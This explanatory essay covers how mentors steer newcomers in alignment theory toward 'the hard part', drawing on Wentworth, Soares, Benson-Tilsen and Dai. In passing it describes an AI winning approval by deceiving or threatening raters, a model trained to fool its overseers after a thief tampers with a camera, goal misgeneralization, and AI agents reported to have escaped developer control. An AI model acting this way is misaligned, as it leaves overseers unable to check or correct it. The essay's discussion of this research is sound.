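# Teaching junior theorists to find the hard part of the alignment problem

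## Why the choice of problem matters so much in alignment theory

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Most alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. A much smaller group, the theorists, works mainly by reasoning and proof. Some senior researchers tell newcomers they mentor to leave the side problems, where progress is easier, and work on "the hard part", the difficulty that any successful plan for alignment would have to solve. A researcher who uses this phrase is always making a claim about where that difficulty lies. This advice matters more in alignment theory than in most research because a theorist can work on the wrong problem for years without finding out.

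### What a theorist does

Much of the work is making a vague idea exact. In *MATS Models*, an account of his teaching in a mentored program for newcomers, John Wentworth (2022) gives the example of planning a party for ten people in one room on one night. Each guest could be doing many other things, so the party is one of a vast number of possible outcomes. To bring it about, the planner's actions have to agree with one another; if half the guests get an invitation with a different time, the party fails. Wentworth then states the general idea that a system that steers part of the world into a small set of states must take actions that consistently point in the same direction. Finally, he tries to express this mathematically. Let P′ be a probability distribution over the states of the world, X, in which the party happens. Then many of the planner's actions must each choose an outcome that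 ranks in a high percentile of E[log P′(X)], the expected logarithm of that probability. This is still rough, but it is much closer to something one could prove or refute than the remark about invitations. It might also apply to a machine with a goal.

Theorists also propose schemes for building an aligned system and look for arguments that the schemes fail. In one simple scheme, developers train one model to predict how a person will rate a piece of behavior, and a second model to produce behavior that the first rates highly. If both become extremely good at their tasks, the second model does whatever leads a person to press the "approve" button, and deceiving or threatening that person may work just as well as being useful. A theorist can learn this about the scheme without running any code. The proposer might respond by giving the raters more cameras and measurements, and the critic would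 then ask what happens if the system can interfere with the cameras. Some mentors have turned this back-and-forth into a training exercise.

One difficulty that comes up often is inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system's goals match the objective it was trained on. Suppose developers reward a game-playing agent for touching a coin that sits at the far right of every training level. An agent that heads for the coin and one that simply runs to the right will earn the same reward, so the developers cannot tell from the score which one they have. If they move the coin, the second agent runs straight past it. In a game, the developers can easily fix this by adding levels with the coin in other places. It is harder to see what to add when a system will meet situations that nobody thought of during training.

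Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when something can fool the sensors or labels that people use to check it. For example, suppose a model guards a diamond in a vault while the owners watch through a camera. A thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and takes the stone. The model may have detected the theft, but the owners still see a diamond. If they train the model to answer the question "Is the diamond there?" and grade its answers by the footage, they reward it for saying yes. This trains the model to predict what they will believe rather than tell them what it has worked out.

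Wentworth regards this kind of tampering as the deep difficulty in ELK. In the worst cases, he argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), it makes a problem undetectable, so developers can neither check nor correct a solution, and they lose the signal they would have trained on. In his view, people start thinking about the core of ELK only when they ask whether they could do without accurate sensor feedback altogether.

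### Why theorists get so little feedback

In many fields, people correct their theories by building things. *MATS Models* gives the example of the transistor's invention, following the writer Jason Crawford. Researchers noticed odd behavior in semiconductors, proposed a theory to explain it and built a device based on that theory. The device did not work quite as predicted, which gave them something new to explain, and they repeated the cycle several times.

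Wentworth explains the value of this loop in terms of information. Only a tiny fraction of the enormous space of possible theories is true or useful, so researchers need a great deal of information to narrow it down, and experiments provide a lot of it. Experiments alone are not enough, because without a theory to guide what they measure, researchers would need a hopeless number of them. He therefore put his 2022 participants into teams of three: a theorist, an experimentalist, and a third person who helped the others state their ideas clearly and wrote them up. He asked for ways of looking at a system that might also reveal things nobody had asked about, rather than experiments that only answered yes or no, which yield at most one bit.

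Alignment theory can draw on experiments with real models. One theory project offered at MATS, the program in which Wentworth was teaching, combines experiments on both leading and tiny models with theorems about AI systems that prove their outputs correct. Another builds on a finding about the geometry of neural networks' internal states.

Most alignment schemes are meant to hold for systems far more capable than any that exist, which makes them hard to test. A test on a current model shows how that model behaves. To apply the result to a much stronger successor, a researcher needs a reason to think the two are alike in the respects that matter, and that reason is itself theory that the test did not check. MATS builds its theory track on the assumption that scaling up today's empirical methods will not settle some of the hardest questions, such as those about agency and trust. Researchers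 who expect trial and error to keep working as systems improve do not share this assumption.

Another mathematician can find an error in a proof, but no comparable check exists for whether the theorem was about the right thing. MATS describes finding the right formalization as part of the work in its theory track. The description of one stream in that track, on when people can justifiably trust AI systems, includes a warning that an applicant with deep mathematics and no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful.

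A newcomer could spend three years proving correct results about a definition of "agent" that leaves out whatever makes advanced systems dangerous. Colleagues would find no mistakes, and the papers would be published. An experimentalist whose new training method makes a model worse will usually know within days, but the theorist gets no comparable feedback. Wentworth describes the same problem for research funders. They can easily measure whether someone is making progress on something, but measuring how much it matters for humanity's survival is very hard. He argues that this gap shapes who stays in the field and what they work on.

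### Streetlighting

*The Field of AI Alignment* opens with an old joke about a drunk man searching for his keys under a streetlight. A policeman helps him look, and after a few minutes asks whether he is sure he lost them there. The man says he lost them in the park, but he is searching under the streetlight because "this is where the light is".

Researchers are streetlighting when they choose a problem because progress on it is easy to see, not because it matters most. Their work may still be competent and honest. Wentworth believes that the large majority of AI safety researchers do this. In his post, he takes this as given and refers readers elsewhere for the detailed arguments. He concedes that under his own account the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. He also admits that he is guessing at what goes on in other people's heads and that they will find this unfair.

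Researchers accused of "streetlighting", or choosing easier problems to avoid the hard ones, have some grounds to object. Wentworth holds that anyone avoiding a hard problem will always find some justification for it. This makes the accusation awkward to answer, because a good reason for choosing an easier problem can sound the same as an excuse. A critical reviewer commenting on Wentworth's post objected that much of what he calls streetlighting is correct prioritization by tractability, and that most of the post amounted to Wentworth, who likes physics-style approaches, complaining that the average researcher's taste differs from his. Another reviewer found the description of streetlighting insightful but doubted that alignment research should be organized around solving one given problem rather than building a deep scientific understanding.

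The drunk in the joke knows that he lost his keys in the park, because he was there, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about where the solution to alignment lies. A mentor who points a newcomer toward the park is relying on an argument, and the shortage of feedback leaves that argument as untested as the newcomer's work.

### How newcomers arrive

Most people come to alignment theory through short programs, small grants and conferences rather than established university departments. Many of them settle on a problem within a few weeks of arriving.

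MATS, one of the larger routes into the field, works from Berkeley and London and now runs three fellowships a year. In its *Summer 2026* announcement, MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest cohort up to then. The next cohort began on September 28, 2026 and lasts ten weeks. The one after it starts in January 2027, lasts twelve weeks, and pays $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel. Fellows apply to one or more of seven tracks, including theory, so only some of them will become theorists. By its own count, MATS has 631 alumni, and 75 percent of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. That is a high retention rate, but it doesn't measure whether those people are working on the right problems.

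People with mathematical training can also start at Iliad, an umbrella organization for applied mathematics in alignment. Its announcement of a 2026 conference invited researchers to Berkeley for five days in August, with free tickets, sessions led by participants and an expected attendance of 150 to 200. Iliad also teaches the Intensive, a four-week introductory course that took 16 of its 40 applicants in April 2026 and requires more mathematics and less coding than a course for research engineers. A three-month mentored fellowship began in September, for which Iliad chose applicants by their estimated mathematical strength, and Iliad (2026) has since added three more cohorts that start between October and December. Iliad says it is hurrying because little time remains before powerful AI arrives. Other newcomers start at AI Safety Camp or on a short grant.

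The choice of problem comes early in these programs. In the MATS stream on trust, the mentor and fellow aim to agree on a topic by the second week. In Anthropic's stream, which is experimental, company researchers pitch projects at the start, fellows have about a week to try some, and assignments follow in week two. Theory fellows must then produce something concrete by the end of the program, such as a paper, a technical report or a formal result, although MATS expects many to keep refining it afterwards. Fellows can apply for an extension of six to twelve months, and roughly four in five applicants get one. A fellow who takes the longest extension could spend about fifteen months on a direction that took shape in the first two weeks, under the influence of one or two senior people.

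Few senior theorists are available to mentor newcomers. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety across 67 active organizations. Only about 12 of them are at organizations he classes as theoretical or as working on agent foundations (the general study of what agents and goals are). He based his figures on team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and calls them intuitive guesses. The 12 also undercounts theorists, because some work at organizations with other labels, such as interpretability, and a list of organizations will miss most people who work alone on a grant. Even if the true figure is several times higher, a handful of mentors can influence how a large share of new theorists understand the subject.

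Researchers disagree about what those mentors should tell newcomers. Some think newcomers should work on the hard part from the start, because solving easier problems brings nobody closer to aligning a system more capable than its makers. Others would start them on tractable problems, where they can expect checkable progress within months, because people learn research by finishing some and tractability is a sound reason to choose a problem. Still others object that "the hard part" is often the mentor's own framing of the subject, which newcomers accept on trust without checking it themselves.

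## The case for sending newcomers to the central difficulty

In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), Wentworth explains how he judges the project ideas people bring him. His first principle is to tackle the Hamming problems, named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues what the most important problems in their field were. Wentworth thinks that alignment researchers go wrong most often, by far, by breaking this rule and looking for clever ways around the hard part or clever reasons to ignore it.

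### Ways around the hard part

Wentworth most often sees researchers evade the hard part by leaving it to a future AI. They plan to align a helper system without understanding the hard part, and then have that system work it out. Others argue that nobody can solve the hard part before powerful AI arrives, so they work on something else. Still others go into field-building, recruiting and training people in the hope that one of them will solve it. Wentworth admits that these are not the most charitable summaries.

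Sensible people have reasons for holding each of these views, and he has since responded to two of them. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), his latest yearly account of his research, he concedes that if powerful AI is close, researchers will have to hand some of the work to AI systems. He still expects human understanding to limit the research, because someone has to be able to tell real progress from work that only looks plausible. He therefore plans to keep working on foundational questions until very late, even if little time is left. He says less against field-building, which he does himself by teaching and by advising on whom to recruit.

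The alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Tom Reed interviewed in June 2026, shares part of this worry even though he thinks the AI companies' plans might work. He points out that all the evidence for those plans comes from models that still fall short of people in important respects.

Wentworth's main argument against avoiding the hard part is that doing so leaves nothing to build on. Suppose a researcher spends three years on a scheme that works only if an AI never tampers with the sensors people use to check it. If tampering turns out to be unavoidable, the scheme fails, and the field knows no more about tampering than it did before. People often complain that alignment research mostly doesn't build on earlier alignment research, and Wentworth thinks this is because most of it avoids the hard part.

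A rival explanation comes from his own side. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who by his own account spent about a decade on the hard problem, wrote in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025) that few people study the important questions, and that when they share what they have learned, others do not build on it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) If Benson-Tilsen is right, work on the hard part also fails to accumulate, partly because of how the field reads and uses its own results. A failed detour can also produce something useful. For instance, tools for looking inside neural networks might help the next researcher even if the scheme they were meant for fails.

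Wentworth does see a use for naive attempts at the start. A beginner who tries simple ideas and sees them fail will keep running into the same obstacles, which he calls taut constraints, and these show where the hard parts are. He says an obstacle that looks fairly solvable probably isn't a hard part. But once people know the hard parts well enough to try to avoid them, they learn little from more naive attempts, and he thinks those who stop making such attempts at that point save several years. His examples of hard parts are understanding agency in general and understanding what goes on inside trained neural networks. He considers a project's examining only a network's outward behavior a warning sign.

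Readers of the post raised two difficulties. One asked what a researcher should do if the hard part is impossible, and suggested trying to prove that it is. In theoretical computer science, an impossibility proof often leads people to restate the problem in a form they can solve. Another reader thought a realistic solution would have to be a "cheat", a method that works without anyone solving the sub-problems. Machine learning is already such a cheat, since it produces working programs that nobody knows how to write by hand. This reader agreed that one must know where the hard parts are to cheat past them, which gives a newcomer a reason to study them, but not necessarily to try to solve them.

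### What a direct attack looks like

Wentworth's own research is on natural abstraction, the idea that the physical world largely determines which summaries of it are useful, so very different minds would arrive at similar ones. He explains it with a gas in a box. Every collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their motion, so an observer who is even slightly unsure of the starting conditions soon loses track of them. After a short time, everything that still helps predict the gas is contained in its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box, even for a superintelligence or an alien. If the concepts that matter for alignment are also natural abstractions, researchers could hope to find them inside an AI system and make them its target.

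He and his collaborators spent most of 2023 and 2024 on a mathematical version of this idea. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system and Λ a candidate summary. They call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so Λ accounts for everything the parts reveal about each other.
- Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

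The energy of a gas fits Wentworth's theory because one can estimate it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and it carries the information that one chunk gives about another far away. Wentworth can check the theory against ordinary physical systems, which gives him some of the feedback that theorists usually lack. He chose the problem because he believes that a broad range of alignment plans get stuck on it.

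Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold, and says one could argue that they are the only rigorous one on the core problem so far. He does not know what the next one will be. One reader of the 2025 update saw much less progress than Wentworth's earlier estimates implied, and compared him to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticized for leaping from a few examples to a general theory. If a full-time researcher's progress is this hard to judge after several years, a newcomer on a ten-week fellowship can hardly expect to convince a funder.

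### Alice, Bob and the funders

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth argues that the field loses the people who try the hard part, even when nobody intends this. He imagines two new researchers who have just finished computer science degrees at mid-ranking universities and enter alignment through a short program or a small grant.

1. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge. Bob spends them on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.
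2. Alice comes to understand much better why her problem is hard, and correctly concludes that she has made no headway on it. Bob has some small but tangible results.
3. Alice moves to technical governance. In other versions of the story she carries on until she burns out, or her funders see no output and stop paying.
4. Bob feels that he is making progress, so he continues, and his funders continue to pay him.

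When this happens across a whole field, most people end up on problems where results come easily. As an invented example, suppose 100 newcomers arrive, and 50 take a hard problem and 50 a tractable one. By the end of their grants, 4 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second have results, and funders renew only those people. That leaves 2 researchers on hard problems and 30 on tractable ones, so the share working on hard problems falls from 50 percent to about 6 percent in one round of grants. If the same rates apply in the next round, it drops below half a percent.

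The arithmetic also shows how much a mentor can change. Each round multiplies the ratio of hard-problem to tractable-problem researchers by the ratio of their success rates, here 4/60, or 1/15. The table gives two variations, also with invented figures.

| Newcomers on hard / tractable problems | Show results, hard | Show results, tractable | Renewed, hard / tractable | Hard-problem share afterwards |
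|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 4% | 60% | 2 / 30 | 6% |
| 80 / 20 | 4% | 60% | 3.2 / 12 | 21% |
| 50 / 50 | 30% | 60% | 15 / 30 | 33% |

In the second row, mentors have persuaded 80 of the 100 newcomers to take hard problems, but most of that gain disappears at the first renewal. In this example, finding people who can make headway helps more, as in the third row. Wentworth similarly wants the field to recruit people with enough background to see a way in, roughly that of a physics postdoc. He wants to give them a community mostly separate from the present one, so that their colleagues reward progress on the core problems. He also thinks that many newcomers recoil from a hard problem before looking for a way in, which would lower the share further.

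As Wentworth concedes, the calculation doesn't show which problems matter. If debate will make advanced AI safe, the funders still renew the same 32 people, but 30 of them are doing the most important work in the field. The model can explain how a field might drift toward easy problems without its researchers noticing, but it cannot show that alignment researchers are making a mistake.

Wentworth offers no data on how sharply funders select. The four-in-five extension rate at MATS is far less selective than the invented rule. If 100 fellows applied, half of them working on hard problems, and all 20 rejections came from that half, 30 of the remaining 80 (37.5 percent) would still be working on hard problems. This does not settle the matter, because renewal rates count only people who ask to stay, and Alice, who left by her own choice, may never apply.

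One reviewer of the post said that Wentworth got checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of MATS fellows. The reviewer also cited commenter Leo Gao's point that in many fields most work is predictably poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. On that view, the falling share matters less than whether the two remaining hard-problem researchers are good and have enough money to continue.

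Wentworth also applies the model to AI companies. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build AGI and needs a safety strategy. One respected thinker holds that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Another's views can be read loosely to allow racing. The executive adopts the second thinker's views, and the version that spreads through the company favors racing even more. Here too the outcome is the same whichever thinker is right. But the executive has a stake in the answer, which is a reason to trust a company's choice of safety theory less. The reviewer who disputed Wentworth's facts agreed that companies have a real incentive to think alignment is easy.

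### Work that takes years however many people join

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since about 2003, distinguishes research that many people can do at once from research in which each step has to wait for the one before. He drew this distinction in arguing against researchers who justify work that speeds up AI by saying it also helps alignment. It is also relevant to newcomers, who might reasonably plan to start with something tractable and turn to the hard part later, when more people and money are available.

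Observing how existing models behave is mostly parallel work, which thousands of people could do at the same time given enough money and alarm. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is, he believes, largely serial. He doubts that anyone could have produced something like general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without withdrawing for several years to rework the ideas. Sometimes the work takes longer than one career, because a field may be built around slightly wrong concepts, and progress then has to wait for people who have learned the technical tools but are young enough to see the problem in a new way.

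In Soares's simplified example, alignment needs 900 years of work that researchers can divide among themselves, plus conceptual work that takes 25 years however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Bringing AGI forward by two years makes success impossible, even if doing so gets all 900 years of shareable work done. Soares thinks 25 years is optimistic if the field has to rethink its concepts several times.

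The argument about serial time wasn't advice to newcomers on what to work on, but it gives mentors a reason to send them to the conceptual work now. Five years spent on experiments use up serial time, and a larger workforce could do those experiments later. The argument also gives newcomers a special role, since they are the people most likely to see the problem afresh.

The argument depends on the conceptual work being slow, and some people sympathetic to such work doubt that it is. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy thought that researchers might solve alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. The commenter argued that conceptual progress can be sudden, and can look to outsiders like one person doing something odd until everybody understands it. The commenter also guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever formed original lines of attack on alignment,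 many of them from similar intellectual backgrounds, so their lack of success is weak evidence about whether the problem can be solved. This supports sending more newcomers to the hard part, preferably with unusual backgrounds, but it removes most of the urgency that comes from Soares's 25 years.

Soares's arithmetic also implies that if the conceptual work takes 25 years and AGI is five years away, even a newcomer who starts today will not finish in time. His argument therefore favors starting early only when there is nearly enough time, or when something else can provide more.

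### Problems that are hard to show to anyone

Benson-Tilsen assumes that the most important problems in alignment tend to be illegible, meaning that other people struggle to see what the problem is or why it matters. Such problems attract less funding and fewer jobs, mentors and collaborators, so researchers neglect them. He thinks they are illegible because minds are large and interconnected, with many aspects that existing concepts don't capture. He says a researcher who insists on neat experiments or neat mathematics will be stuck working on what is easiest to study.

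Replying to a reader, he compared the task to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In his comparison, most current alignment research is like making nicer naked-eye sketches of the moon. Some work on the inside of neural networks is like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to telescopes and camera lenses. Most theoretical work on agents is like mathematicians playing with ideas that will one day become calculus, which a moonshot needs but which takes a very long time to develop. A much faster approach might also exist, but he does not know what it is and thinks nobody else does either. The comparison is harsh even on theorists of Wentworth's kind, and a mentor who agrees with it has little to assign.

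He does not press newcomers to make the sacrifice. He tells them to keep a way out and suggests doing some legible work alongside. He would rather someone said plainly that the sacrifice was too great than took a loosely related job and pretended it addressed the hard part.

Wei Dai reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and he assumes that they are unlikely to release an AI system while a problem they understand remains unsolved. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for illegible ones, so work on the most legible problems could do more harm than good. But Dai ranks making illegible problems understandable above solving them, because leaders may never use the solution to a problem they don't recognize.

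A skeptical reader objected that leaders do not wait, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". If legible problems are usually the important ones and leaders go ahead regardless, Dai's advice would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work. In an early reply, Wentworth doubted Dai's reason but kept a version of the conclusion, arguing that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for winning people's approval.

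Dai himself reports a counterargument by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment theorist. Christiano argues that a legible problem, aligning today's models, may have to be solved before less legible ones, such as aligning much stronger models.

One weakness of the illegibility argument is that confused problems are also hard to explain, and an outsider sees little difference between them and important ones. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* pointed out that if good work is illegible for years, funders can hardly decide whom to support. Neglect is therefore poor evidence that a problem matters. Dai's critic suspected that any list of neglected problems would include many that were neglected for good reason.

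### Advocates who now put stopping AI first

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares still thought humanity could solve technical problems of this difficulty when it put its mind to them, but his hope was fading because nobody seemed to be working on the "hard bits". He followed this with a discussion of current research proposals to explain why he considered the problem neglected. Wentworth refers readers to that discussion for the detailed case that his own essay leaves out.

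By January 2024 Soares had changed his mind about who should attempt the work. MIRI (2024) announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research, because it thought alignment research very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. According to a footnote, Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should instead enhance human intelligence first so that smarter people could solve the problem. In a follow-up on its communications strategy, MIRI said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

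In a dissent printed with the January announcement, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI argued that research was the institute's greater advantage in the medium and long term. The research she wanted was mostly technical work in support of regulation, such as safety standards, so even she did not call for a direct attack on the hard part.

MIRI held the same position in 2026. In its June newsletter, it described its work since the change of strategy as informing policymakers and the public about the need for a global halt, and the new research papers it announced came from its governance team. In September, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked a year since Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a review that discussed at length the AI agents that had escaped their developers' control that summer.

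Soares gave the current version of the argument in Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* ("If I am right, there will be no survivors", 2026), a Portuguese-language interview. He compared AI companies' safety teams to alchemists who install extractor fans in the laboratory, which helps but doesn't make the potion of immortality work. He proposes a political solution in which the United States and China track advanced chips as they would fissile material, and he thinks an agreement between those two countries alone would be enough to stop any company from building superintelligence.

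Benson-Tilsen agrees about the priority. He begins his advice to people attacking the core problems by saying he doesn't especially think they should, because he thinks stopping AGI research matters more and enhancing human intelligence is a better investment. Wentworth remains the clearest example of someone who tells others to work on the hard part and still works on it himself.

For a newcomer, this weakens the advocates' case. MIRI is pessimistic that alignment research will produce results in time unless governments give it longer, so its leaders' belief that the hard part is neglected is no longer advice to work on it. MIRI's change of strategy also left former staff in agent foundations looking for an institutional home. Several of them sought funding through a new network called AFFINE, which received only relatively small amounts, according to a comment on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter.

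## The case for starting newcomers on tractable problems

Many of Wentworth's critics share his worry that researchers drift toward easy problems, but disagree with him about what newcomers should do about it. They think newcomers should start with problems they can make progress on, because they learn more that way and because the work is often more valuable to the field.

### Choosing problems by tractability

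LessWrong, where Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment*, asks its users to review each year's posts some time later. One reviewer gave the essay −4 points. This was most likely Thomas Kwa, because the announcement of the *voting results for the 2024 review* mentions "Thomas's review of John's postmortem", and Kwa had made the same argument in a comment when the essay came out. The comment also describes the opposite error, perseveration, in which a researcher keeps working on an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach. Kwa guesses that perseveration has been about as common in alignment as streetlighting, and points to the leading researchers of 2018, many of whose research programs have made little progress since.

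Wentworth's side has a good reply when a plan needs all of its parts. Suppose a plan requires solving an easier problem, A, and a harder one, C. The forum post *Focus on the Hardest Part First* argues that all the effort spent on A is wasted if nobody can solve C, and that researchers may not notice this because quick feedback on A makes them feel they are making progress. The post allows for starting with A if doing so helps with C or shows whether C can be solved.

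Suppose, for illustration, that A has a 50 percent chance of being solved and C has an independent 1 percent chance. The plan then has a 0.5 percent chance of working (0.5 × 0.01).

| What one newcomer adds | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving C | Chance the plan works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Ten points to A | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| One point to C | 50% | 2% | 1.0% |
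| A tenth of a point to C | 50% | 1.1% | 0.55% |

A newcomer who could add ten points to A should work on C instead only if they could add more than a fifth of a point to it. So even if C is the bottleneck, the right choice depends on how much the newcomer could add to each.

The figures are also based on the assumption that solving A has no value without C. One reader, who had thought about this argument in the context of software businesses, would attack the hardest part first only if the whole problem can be solved, most of the value isn't available without the hardest part, and it isn't easy to check that the approaches to the easier parts will work. The reader thought this combination almost never occurs. Wentworth would presumably say that alignment is one of the exceptions. But A has value of its own if a partial solution makes early AI systems somewhat safer or gives researchers more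 time.

Critics also object that the joke about the drunk man is a poor analogy, because work on an easy problem often gives clues about a harder one, while looking under the streetlight tells him almost nothing about where in the park his keys are. GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the most effective charities, began with global health partly because the evidence there was clearest, though one of its founders, Holden Karnofsky, suspected that the best opportunities lay elsewhere. Even in this well-studied field, GiveWell discovered in 2011 that a widely used estimate for one deworming treatment, $3.41 for each year of healthy life saved, rested on a spreadsheet with five errors. Correcting them raised the estimate about a hundredfold. GiveWell's staff learned how such estimates go wrong by working in a field where they could check them, and then moved on to harder questions.

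Easy measures can also mislead for years. In the 1980s, cardiologists judged new drugs by whether they suppressed irregular heartbeats, because that was quicker to measure than whether patients lived longer. A large trial later found that patients taking some of these drugs died more often. The cardiologists could discover this because deaths are easy to count, but an alignment researcher with a misleading measure may have no comparable test.

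MIRI, whose leaders now make the most pessimistic case about the hard part, started with simplified problems in 2013. One defender of its strategy expected some of the mathematical models to have no direct use in a real AI, but thought they might lead to deeper ideas. MIRI's example shows that a group committed to the hard part thought it reasonable to begin with simplified problems, though given its later pessimism, it doesn't show that this route works.

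Wei Dai's updateless decision theory is a more encouraging case. In this theory, an agent chooses the policy that would have been best overall, rather than revising its beliefs and then choosing. Small, well-defined puzzles helped prepare for the theory by providing a list of questions to answer. In one of them, Sleeping Beauty, experimenters wake a person once or twice depending on a coin toss, erase her memory in between, and ask how likely it is that the coin landed heads. But Dai doubts that most of the dozens of academic papers on Sleeping Beauty helped after the first few. He made progress by looking for one idea that would solve many of the puzzles at once.

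Leo Gao compared alignment research with the history of AI. Many language-processing researchers once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers that made no progress on real understanding. Gao thinks their view was reasonable, and they were right about many of the weaknesses, but the networks turned out to be enormous progress. He concluded that work toward a hard problem often does not look like an attack on it. He estimates that at least 90 percent of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, are useless for building AGI, yet the field still advances alarmingly fast.

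Wentworth answered that he worried less about the amount of bad work than about bad work spreading best in alignment. Gao replied that this had been true in AI as well, where many academics disliked OpenAI's GPT-2 and almost nobody noticed the first major paper on how performance improves with scale. Wentworth judges a tractable problem by whether the work would still matter once researchers had solved the rest of alignment and several other things had changed. He largely accepts that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, passes this test. He thinks it might be on track to handle the core problems if there were about ten times as much time as he expects. He rejected four other areas that Gao proposed, including the study of how networks generalize, with an exception for one theoretical approach. He did not say why, and readers asked him to explain.

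This narrows the dispute considerably, since Wentworth accepts that some research with visible progress bears on the hard part, and Gao accepts that most of it doesn't. A newcomer therefore needs to know which tractable problems bear on the hard part, and telling them to avoid streetlighting doesn't help them identify these.

Limited time is another reason to choose tractable work. One reader argued that if powerful AI is five years away or less, companies will not adopt a new approach in time, so only work that fits existing methods can affect the outcome. Soares's arithmetic supports the same conclusion. But Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers suggest that the most measurable problems may soon require fewer juniors.

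### Learning by finishing something

Many research skills are hard to learn from a description. Someone who finishes a small problem has to decide what would count as a result, discover that their first version was wrong, and explain the work to someone who isn't already interested. A newcomer who spends the same months on a problem they can't get started on may do none of this, so many mentors treat a finished project as training even if its result hardly matters.

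A doctoral student in physics replied to Wentworth's essay that they wanted to help with alignment but had no research ideas, and worried that MATS would lead to streetlight research. The student had already taken on several projects without adequate background and worked them out. A supporter of the program answered that even a useless project there would teach the student one area deeply and a dozen others slightly, and bring them into arguments with people who must justify their priorities. The supporter thought the student had little to lose, since they were not yet working on alignment and could drop the project afterwards.

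Benson-Tilsen disagreed. He thought the program would use up motivation the student could have put into real research, and that the pressure to do visible work would continue afterwards, when the student had to apply for an extension and the next grant. He would rather someone gave the student $30,000 a year to think about the problem from the beginning. A person who helps run MATS defended its mentorship and the criticism fellows get from one another, but agreed that fellows shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early.

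Neither side offered evidence about what happens to people who take each route. Both effects are probably real, and their size probably varies with the person. A physicist who has already completed difficult projects gains less from a small one than a recent graduate who has completed none.

Wentworth himself recommends practicing on solvable problems. He suggests that people who want experience with new problems pick some interesting ones, preferably outside AI, and work on them for a while. Nobody will mistake work outside AI for progress on alignment, and the researcher's reputation, funding and colleagues won't all become tied to a side problem.

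One junior researcher thinks that almost all juniors spend too long producing papers, but still sees large benefits in having one good paper, because it shows that a person can do research and makes later applications easier. The same researcher warned, however, that hard problems require a deep understanding that people don't necessarily get from problems easy enough to finish during a program like MATS. People with stable funding, such as doctoral students, can spend longer learning first.

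The skills that tractable work teaches may also be the wrong ones. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth imagines Carol, who reaches the core of ELK, sees nowhere to start and turns away within seconds. She then adds an assumption that makes the problem easier and claims the problem is impossible without it. Wentworth considers this a rationalization. He reports that people apparently did the same thing very reliably at a workshop where they had to plan solutions to puzzle-game levels before making a move. Yet adding an assumption also fits the standard advice of the mathematician George Pólya, who told students stuck on a problem to try an easier related one first. What matters is whether Carol later removes the assumption, and a mentor who assigns tractable problems can ask about that directly.

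### Following curiosity

Another LessWrong reviewer, the one who doubted that alignment should be organized around solving one given problem, gave the essay +4 points. This reviewer thinks people can do excellent alignment research by following their curiosity and taste, without trying to solve the problem directly. On this view, nobody needs to know in advance which piece of scientific understanding will matter.

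This is an argument against assigning newcomers the hard part, but it doesn't support giving them easy work, since a curious person may well choose something obscure that takes years. The reviewer also limited the argument to people whose curiosity and taste are already well developed, which excludes many beginners. For them, the case for tractable problems depends on the earlier claim that people develop taste by finishing things.

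Benson-Tilsen answers in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* that researchers who avoid the size and complexity of minds will end up doing ordinary science, which he calls great but too slow to solve alignment. One reader similarly feared that physicists, left to themselves, would pursue whatever interested them and "solve" alignment, with 139 caveats, by 2178. So whether curiosity is a good enough guide depends partly on how much time remains, which the reviewer did not address.

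### What the hard part costs a junior researcher

The most immediate drawback of starting on a hard problem is having nothing to show. A senior theorist with a reputation can go several years without a result, but a newcomer on a short grant has to apply again within months, and the selection effect Wentworth describes works against them. Newcomers will also tend to find fewer mentors and collaborators on the illegible problems that Benson-Tilsen considers most important.

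Nobody seems to have measured how often working on the hard part ends a career. MATS's published retention rate doesn't separate alumni who worked on the hard part from those who chose something tractable. Benson-Tilsen has mentored a number of people on the hard problem, but says he doesn't know how well it worked. The remaining evidence is anecdotal, and much of it comes from people who responded to Wentworth's essay. They are not a random sample, since people with a grievance are more likely to write.

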